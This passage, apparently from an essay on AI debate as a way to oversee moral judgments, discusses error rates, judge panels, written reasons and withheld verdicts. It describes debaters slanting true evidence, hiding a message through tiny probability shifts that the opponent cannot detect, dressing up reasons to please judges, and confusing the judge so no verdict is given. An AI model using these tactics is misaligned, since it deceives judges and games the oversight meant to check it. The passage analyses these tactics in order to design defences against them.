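The post recognises that the share depends on which questions are counted. Skilled debaters may steer towards odd questions that people rarely face and often get wrong, so a rule that marks 5% of ordinary questions could mark most of the questions in a debate. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers. One suggestion in reply was to pay for more expert judgment, and another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly.

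Neither suggestion settles what counts as an error in ethics. The judge's pity for a frightened patient may be a bias or the best reason for the lie. If Bob is defending honesty, he will want to block appeals to that pity. Whoever decides what he may block also decides part of the case, so it seems safest to exclude only matters of style and false facts.

Even if a rule admitted only true statements, debaters could still slant their evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which the opponent had no reason to contest.

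In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each of T steps and shifts every report by a small amount Δ to hint at a hidden message. If Δ is small enough, the opponent cannot distinguish the shift from ordinary sampling error, and the verdict hardly changes. But the hints accumulate, and the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until there is nothing left to reveal. A debater that halves Δ can therefore compensate by speaking for four times as many steps.

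Holland and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average shift over the last W steps. The smallest shift this catches is proportional to 1/√W, so a window four times as long catches a shift half as large, but the judge has more to check. They proved this for idealised debaters and did not test it on people. The proof also measures the shift from what a human oracle would say, and a moral question may have no agreed neutral answer to measure from.

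Comparing many speeches can reveal a pattern that no single speech shows. Suppose a model defending honesty takes all its examples of lying doctors from private hospitals. If it also picks private hospitals when it defends the lie, the slant probably comes from the model and not from the case. Swapping sides can reveal the slant, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

### Panels, reasons and undecided cases

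A panel of judges protects against one judge's prejudice. In court, the whole panel hears the same lawyer, but AI debate can improve on this by letting each member hear a different run of the debate, so that one brilliant speech can't sway them all. The members should also differ in their values, because judges who share a prejudice will confirm it.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments on factual questions support using different models on a panel more than they support making the panel larger. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%. Panels of copies of a single model fell from 51% to 48% after discussion, though that drop may have been due to chance. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of a model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Carro and colleagues did not choose the models in the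 mixed panels for their moral outlooks.

On a moral question, the developer who picks the panel of judges can largely determine the result, and a majority vote then hides that influence. It would be more honest to publish how the judges split, showing, for example, that those who start from patients' rights favour X and those who start from kindness favour Y.

Giving written reasons takes little work and lets outsiders check a verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) requires models that debate moral verdicts to give their reasons in at most two paragraphs. But as in court, the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their AI judges occasionally named a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just given.

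A referee can test an AI judge's reasons by deleting the argument they rely on and rerunning the case many times. If the same side wins just as often without it, the argument probably didn't decide the verdict. Courts can't do this, and these studies didn't try it. Debaters trained on the verdicts may also learn to supply sentences that look good in a judge's reasons.

The judge could also decline to decide, or decide only a narrower question. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment* allows neither, since a model must choose one of five verdicts and can express doubt only in its explanation. The protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind returns no answer when small changes along the way could alter the result. They consider this safe, but not very useful if it happens often.

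The people who judged debates for Carro and colleagues were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and just 28% of the verdicts met it. Confidence is a poor filter for moral questions, though, because a dogmatic judge is confident about everything. Withholding verdicts may also encourage bad behaviour in training, because a debater that is likely to lose does better if it confuses the judge and no verdict is given.

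A better test is whether the same side wins no matter which model argues for it. X fails this test in the doctor's case, since it won only half of its runs when the weaker model defended it, and its average matched what the judge thought beforehand. The referee should withhold the verdict and keep it out of training. It could then try a narrower question, about a patient who has asked twice and says he needs to put his affairs in order. Suppose X now wins about 85% of runs, whichever model defends it and whichever way the judge initially leaned. The referee could record a verdict for that patient and leave the question open for one who asks only in passing.
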